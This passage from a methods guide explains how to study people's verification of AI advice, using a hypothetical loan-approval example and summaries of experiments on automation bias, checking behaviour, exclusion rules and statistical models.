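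The group without advice shows how much the mixed evidence alone bends the cursor's path. When those officers refuse a loan to someone with strong finances and an expiring contract, their cursors may still drift towards Approve. If the cursors of officers who refuse against the AI's advice drift further, the recommendation probably attracted them. This comparison is likely to understate the effect, because the officers whom the AI attracted most will have approved the loan and so are left out.

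If the 90 paths look like the 60, the bank has no reason to record the cursor, because the officers' answers to the question about the applicant's job would already show which of them misread the record.

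## Finding out whether more checking gives better decisions

Suppose the bank goes back to its loan boards and finds that officers who opened B's employment record followed the wrong recommendation 20% of the time, while those who left it closed followed it 60% of the time. Getting more officers to open the record will prevent bad loans only if opening it caused the difference. The bank can't infer that unless the two groups of officers are otherwise comparable. Officers would also have to read the record, understand it and act on it.

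### Between opening an item and using it

In the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. The extra time may be a result of noticing the contradiction rather than what prevented the error, because the two groups had read at the same speed while the aid was right.

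In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey looked more closely at such errors in the experiment with 88 students. After the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, they asked the students which readings they had opened and how those readings related to each other. Of the 11 students who followed the diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but seemed to have little or no awareness of what they had seen. The remaining student may have understood the readings and trusted the aid anyway.

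Across the two experiments, students made 16 of their 29 errors after opening every necessary reading, so requiring everyone to do so could have prevented at most 13. Similarly, nearly half of the medical students who opened the right drug page despite incorrect alerts still prescribed the dangerous medicine.

### People who check because they are unsure

Officers may open the record because they already have doubts. Suppose half of 100 officers know the local employers well and feel confident, while the other half are unsure. The table shows how many of them choose the right applicant:

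| | Opened the record | Left it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Confident officers | 10 officers, 90% right | 40 officers, 80% right |
| Unsure officers | 40 officers, 50% right | 10 officers, 30% right |
| All officers | 50 officers, 58% right | 50 officers, 70% right |

In both groups, officers who opened the record made better decisions than those who didn't, by 10 and 20 points. Yet they did worse overall, because most of them were unsure. The bias can also make checking look more useful than it is, if careful officers both open more cells and think harder about them. *The Decision to Verify* found that people were more likely to open a web page when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, so doubt does affect who checks.

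Recording can change behaviour too. An officer who knows that the bank logs every click may open cells just to appear careful. The browser extension in *The Decision to Verify* showed participants which addresses it had recorded and let them delete any, which protects privacy but also lets people alter the data. If recording makes everyone check a little more, a randomised comparison between groups is still fair, but both groups will seem more careful than they would be at work.

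### A hiring dashboard with planted errors

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether people who check more make better decisions, and whether instructions can get people to check more. They had 93 participants, mostly psychology students, act as HR professionals. In each of two tasks, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, first for head of a marketing department and then for manager of a psychosocial facility.

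A dashboard rated the applicants and made three errors per task. It overrated two people who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". The opening screen showed all ten ratings. Clicking on an applicant opened an overview of that person's background, with detail pages on education, abilities and personality. The next level was a transcript of the applicant's chat with a personality-testing chatbot. Participants could discover the errors only on the background and detail pages. The software logged time, clicks and pages visited at each level.

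The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of the instructions. One group got general information about the dashboard. A second group also read that such systems make errors and that participants should check the dashboard's ratings. A third read that they were legally responsible for the decision. Half of each group saw a single matching score for each applicant, and the other half saw ratings on three criteria.

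People who made more use of the background and detail pages tended to choose more of the right applicants, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.49 across both tasks and all three measures. For the transcripts, which couldn't reveal the errors, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.23. We would expect this pattern if checking the right pages helped. But diligent people may both visit more pages and reason more carefully about what they find, and these simple correlations can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of careful reasoning.

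The warning provides a better test, because chance decided who received it. In the first task, it had these effects:

| Average per person, first task | General information | Warned about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| Time on detail pages | 48 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Time on background pages | 234 seconds | 121 seconds |
| Right applicants chosen, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 |

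Only the difference in detail pages was statistically significant. In the second task, the warned group chose 4.39 right applicants on average, and the group given general information chose 4.46. So the warning increased checking without detectably improving selections. The reminder about responsibility changed neither checking nor selections, perhaps because people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them.

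This doesn't prove that checking was useless. In the first task, the correlation of 0.49 corresponds to about 0.036 more right selections for each extra detail page. If every page really had that effect, the warned group's seven extra pages would have added:

6.9 × 0.036 ≈ 0.25 right selections

The warned group actually did 0.29 better, but the groups had only 28 and 33 people, so the margin of error is about 0.4 either way. The same calculation gives a predicted gain of 0.14 in the second task, but the warned group did 0.07 worse. The results are consistent with either a modest benefit or no benefit. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.29 would take roughly 120 people per group. The task was also easy, which left little room for improvement.

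Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. However, two of the four statements they rated were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking them. The scale is therefore partly another measure of checking, not of decision quality.

### Why time and page counts disagreed

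The warned group visited nearly twice as many detail pages but spent about half as long on the background pages. In total, they spent 231 seconds on the levels below the opening screen, compared with 310 for the group with general information. A researcher who logged only time would have concluded that the warning made people check less.

People who move quickly through many pages have a high page count but a low viewing time. The ten-minute limit also meant that time spent on one page left less for the others. Viewing time includes pauses for thinking, and it varied widely. On the detail pages, the group with general information had a mean of 48 seconds and a standard deviation of 77.

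Kupfer and colleagues compared the warned group with the group given general information on three measures at three levels in two tasks, a total of 18 comparisons. Four were significant, and three of those were for the transcripts in the second task, where participants couldn't find the errors. In a repeat of the experiment, the main measure could be whether people opened the pages of the three wrongly rated applicants.

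Every participant had the dashboard, including those in what the researchers call the control group, so the experiment can't show whether the dashboard made people stop searching sooner or whether they would have chosen better without it. If both overrated applicants were in the dashboard's top five, someone who accepted those five would have scored at most 3. Averages above 4 suggest that most people corrected some errors, but people reading the ten CVs without the dashboard might have scored 3.5 or 4.7.

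### A chatbot that taught people to check

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested a chatbot designed to encourage checking. They asked each of 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group saw an ordinary page of search results. A second also saw an AI summary, which the researchers had instructed to answer wrongly. A third had the same summary plus a chatbot that coached them in judging sources and refused to give the answer.

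| | Search results only | With AI summary | With AI summary and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened, by those who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Results opened, by everyone | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.69 |

The wrong summary clearly reduced accuracy. People with the coach did nine points better than those with the summary alone, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance in groups of 81 and 92.

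Of the 92 people who had the coach, 89 wrote to it, nearly all of them before searching. They spent about three minutes on this on average, in a study the researchers had expected to take seven, so a log of total activity would have shown the coached group as highly engaged. The researchers explain the results by saying that time spent chatting replaced time spent exploring sources. Because the coach was assigned at random, it very probably did reduce the share of people who opened a result. The reason is less certain, because people may have been tired or may have felt that the conversation was enough.

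Overall, 62% of people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. The interfaces explain some of this gap, because people with the ordinary results page opened results more often and also answered better. If accuracy had depended only on the interface, those who opened a result would have been right 55.6% of the time and the others 51.3%. The interfaces therefore explain about 4 of the 22 percentage points. The rest could come from reading the sources or from differences between people who chose to read them and people who didn't.

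More reading wouldn't necessarily have helped everyone, since people mostly chose results that said yes. When the text under a result gave a clear yes or no, 97% of first clicks went to a yes. On the melatonin and jet lag question, where the right answer was yes, 89% of people got it right, compared with 42% and 33% on the other two questions, where the right answer was no.

### Changing how much people check

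The most direct way to measure the value of checking is to change it at random. Suppose the bank gives half its officers an employment cell that opens at once and the other half one that takes ten seconds. In the fast group, 60% open the cell and 40% follow the wrong advice. In the slow group, 40% open it and 44% follow the advice. Dividing one difference by the other gives the effect of opening the cell:

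(44 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.20

So opening the record lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points among officers whose checking depends on the delay. The simple comparison at the start of this section gave 40 points, and half of that gap would come from differences between officers. The method assumes that the delay affects decisions only by changing whether officers open the record. A warning about errors is less suitable than a delay because it can make people distrust the advice without opening anything.

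Even a large change in checking may leave accuracy unchanged if the sources don't help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 people answered hard medical questions with a language model's help. One group saw a diagram showing how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no information about uncertainty. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 64.6% and 65.7%. The diagram may have given people the same help as the links, or the links may have been little use for questions this difficult. One participant who reported checking carefully got only half the yes-or-no questions right.

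### Counting the people who opened nothing

Logs of checking often include many people who checked nothing, and an ordinary average or regression can misrepresent such data. Bink and colleagues reported no significant difference between their groups in the number of results people opened. But their averages, which range from 1.62 to 2.00, match their total of 311 openings only if the averages exclude the 95 people who opened nothing. With those people included, the coached group opened, on average, fewer than half as many results as the group with search results only.

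A hurdle model avoids this by separately estimating the share of people who open anything and how much those people open. Multiplying the two gives the overall average, which for the coached group is 0.424 × 1.62 ≈ 0.69. Most of the difference between the groups here comes from the share of people who opened nothing. Comparing only the people who opened something needs care, because those groups are no longer random samples of the same population.

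A zero-inflated model instead assumes that zeros come from two kinds of people, those who never check and those who sometimes do but happened not to this time. It makes sense when each person makes several decisions, because researchers can then tell the two kinds apart. Researchers can also check whether a result depends on the zeros. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey of AI users, separately analysed whether people verified answers and how many sources they used, then confirmed that people who never verified didn't account for the pattern in the number of sources.

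### Repeated answers from the same people

In the experiment on uncertainty, 192 people gave 8 answers each, or 1,536 in total. Answers from one person tend to be alike, so they carry less information than 1,536 answers from different people. In planning the study, the researchers assumed that 20% of the variation would come from stable differences between people. The usual correction for comparing groups is then:

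1 + (8 − 1) × 0.20 = 2.4

1,536 / 2.4 = 640 answers' worth of information

Researchers usually deal with this by adding random effects to their model. For the bank, the model might be:

log-odds of accepting wrong advice = baseline + effect of the warning + officer's tendency + board's difficulty

The model estimates how much officers and boards vary, so that one unusually trusting officer or one confusing board isn't mistaken for an effect of the warning. Accounting for differences between boards matters as much as accounting for differences between officers. In the search experiment, accuracy differed by more than 50 points between medical questions, far more than between interfaces. A study with only three questions can't show how people would do on others, however many people take part.

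A further step separates differences between people from changes within a person. Suppose the loan boards are either easy or hard:

| | Cells opened, easy boards | Right, easy boards | Cells opened, hard boards | Right, hard boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 3 | 90% | 7 | 60% |
| Luis | 6 | 95% | 10 | 75% |

Luis opens 8 cells on average and is right 85% of the time, while Dana opens 5 and is right 75% of the time. But each of them does worse on the boards where they open more, because those boards are harder. A model with one term for checking would combine these opposite patterns into a number that describes neither. The bank can instead enter each officer's average number of openings as one term, and how far above or below that average they were on each board as another. *The Decision to Verify* used this split for visits to other AI sources. Neither term proves that checking affects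 accuracy, since careful officers differ from others in many ways and people check more when a case is difficult.

### Right and wrong advice

As with the delivery cars, averages over right and wrong advice can hide overreliance. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about science. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Participants could check them against the full article, three relevant passages or another AI's explanation, depending on their group. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but acceptance did. Because accepting a right answer raises accuracy and accepting a wrong one lowers it, the two averages are enough to work out the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

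share accepted = 0.5 − (accuracy − acceptance) / (2 × 0.30)

| Evidence available | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 91% |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 98% |

People with the AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those with the full article. Their overall accuracy was only five points lower because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. *The Decision to Verify* describes a similar case. Trust in chatbots was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was right and lower accuracy when it was wrong, so the combined analysis showed almost no relationship.

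### Removing the people who rely most

Excluding officers who open nothing can hide search truncation, and excluding very fast participants can hide overreliance, because the most extreme form of overreliance is accepting everything quickly.

Suppose 20 of 100 officers accept every recommendation within seconds, and the other 80 accept 25% of the wrong ones. Overall, the officers accept 40% of the wrong recommendations. In a second group of 100, a warning turns 15 of the 20 fast officers into ordinary ones. That group accepts:

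0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 25% ≈ 29%

The warning cut overreliance by 11 points. But if the bank excludes the fast officers from both groups, it finds 25% overreliance in each and concludes that the warning did nothing.

Published exclusion rules come close to this. *The Decision to Verify* excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions, three of which it got wrong, and finished in under 300 seconds. Kupfer and colleagues removed four people whose times were far below average in both tasks. Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's answers on any article where they finished in under 30 seconds or opened too little of the evidence, and replaced anyone who did this on two or more articles. Their 60% therefore describes people who mostly opened the explanation, and the figure for everyone could be higher.

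Some exclusion rules remove both people who rush and people who check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) excluded 17 people whose average response time was under five seconds and another 17 who reported using outside sources. That suits an experiment on how an assistant persuades people, but the remaining sample can't show how often people rush or check.

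Screening people with a practice board before they see the advice is safer. If the bank also wants to exclude people who answer too quickly, it can set the cutoff below the time anyone would need to read the recommendation alone. It should report how many people it removed from each group, and give the main result both with and without them.

### A checklist for published studies

- Did the researchers log whether people opened the item that exposed the error, or only total time and clicks?
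- Did a comparison group do the same task without any AI advice? A "control group" may just be people who got the advice without a warning.
- What did the researchers assign at random? If people chose for themselves how much to check, a link between checking and accuracy is only a correlation.
- Did anyone ask participants what they had seen, so that misreading the evidence can be told apart from ignoring it?
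- Are the results for right and wrong advice separate?
- Do the averages include people who opened nothing?
- Would someone who quickly accepted every recommendation have stayed in the sample?
- Does the analysis allow for several answers from each person, and for differences between questions?
- If more checking didn't improve decisions, were there enough people, and was the task hard enough, for an improvement to show?
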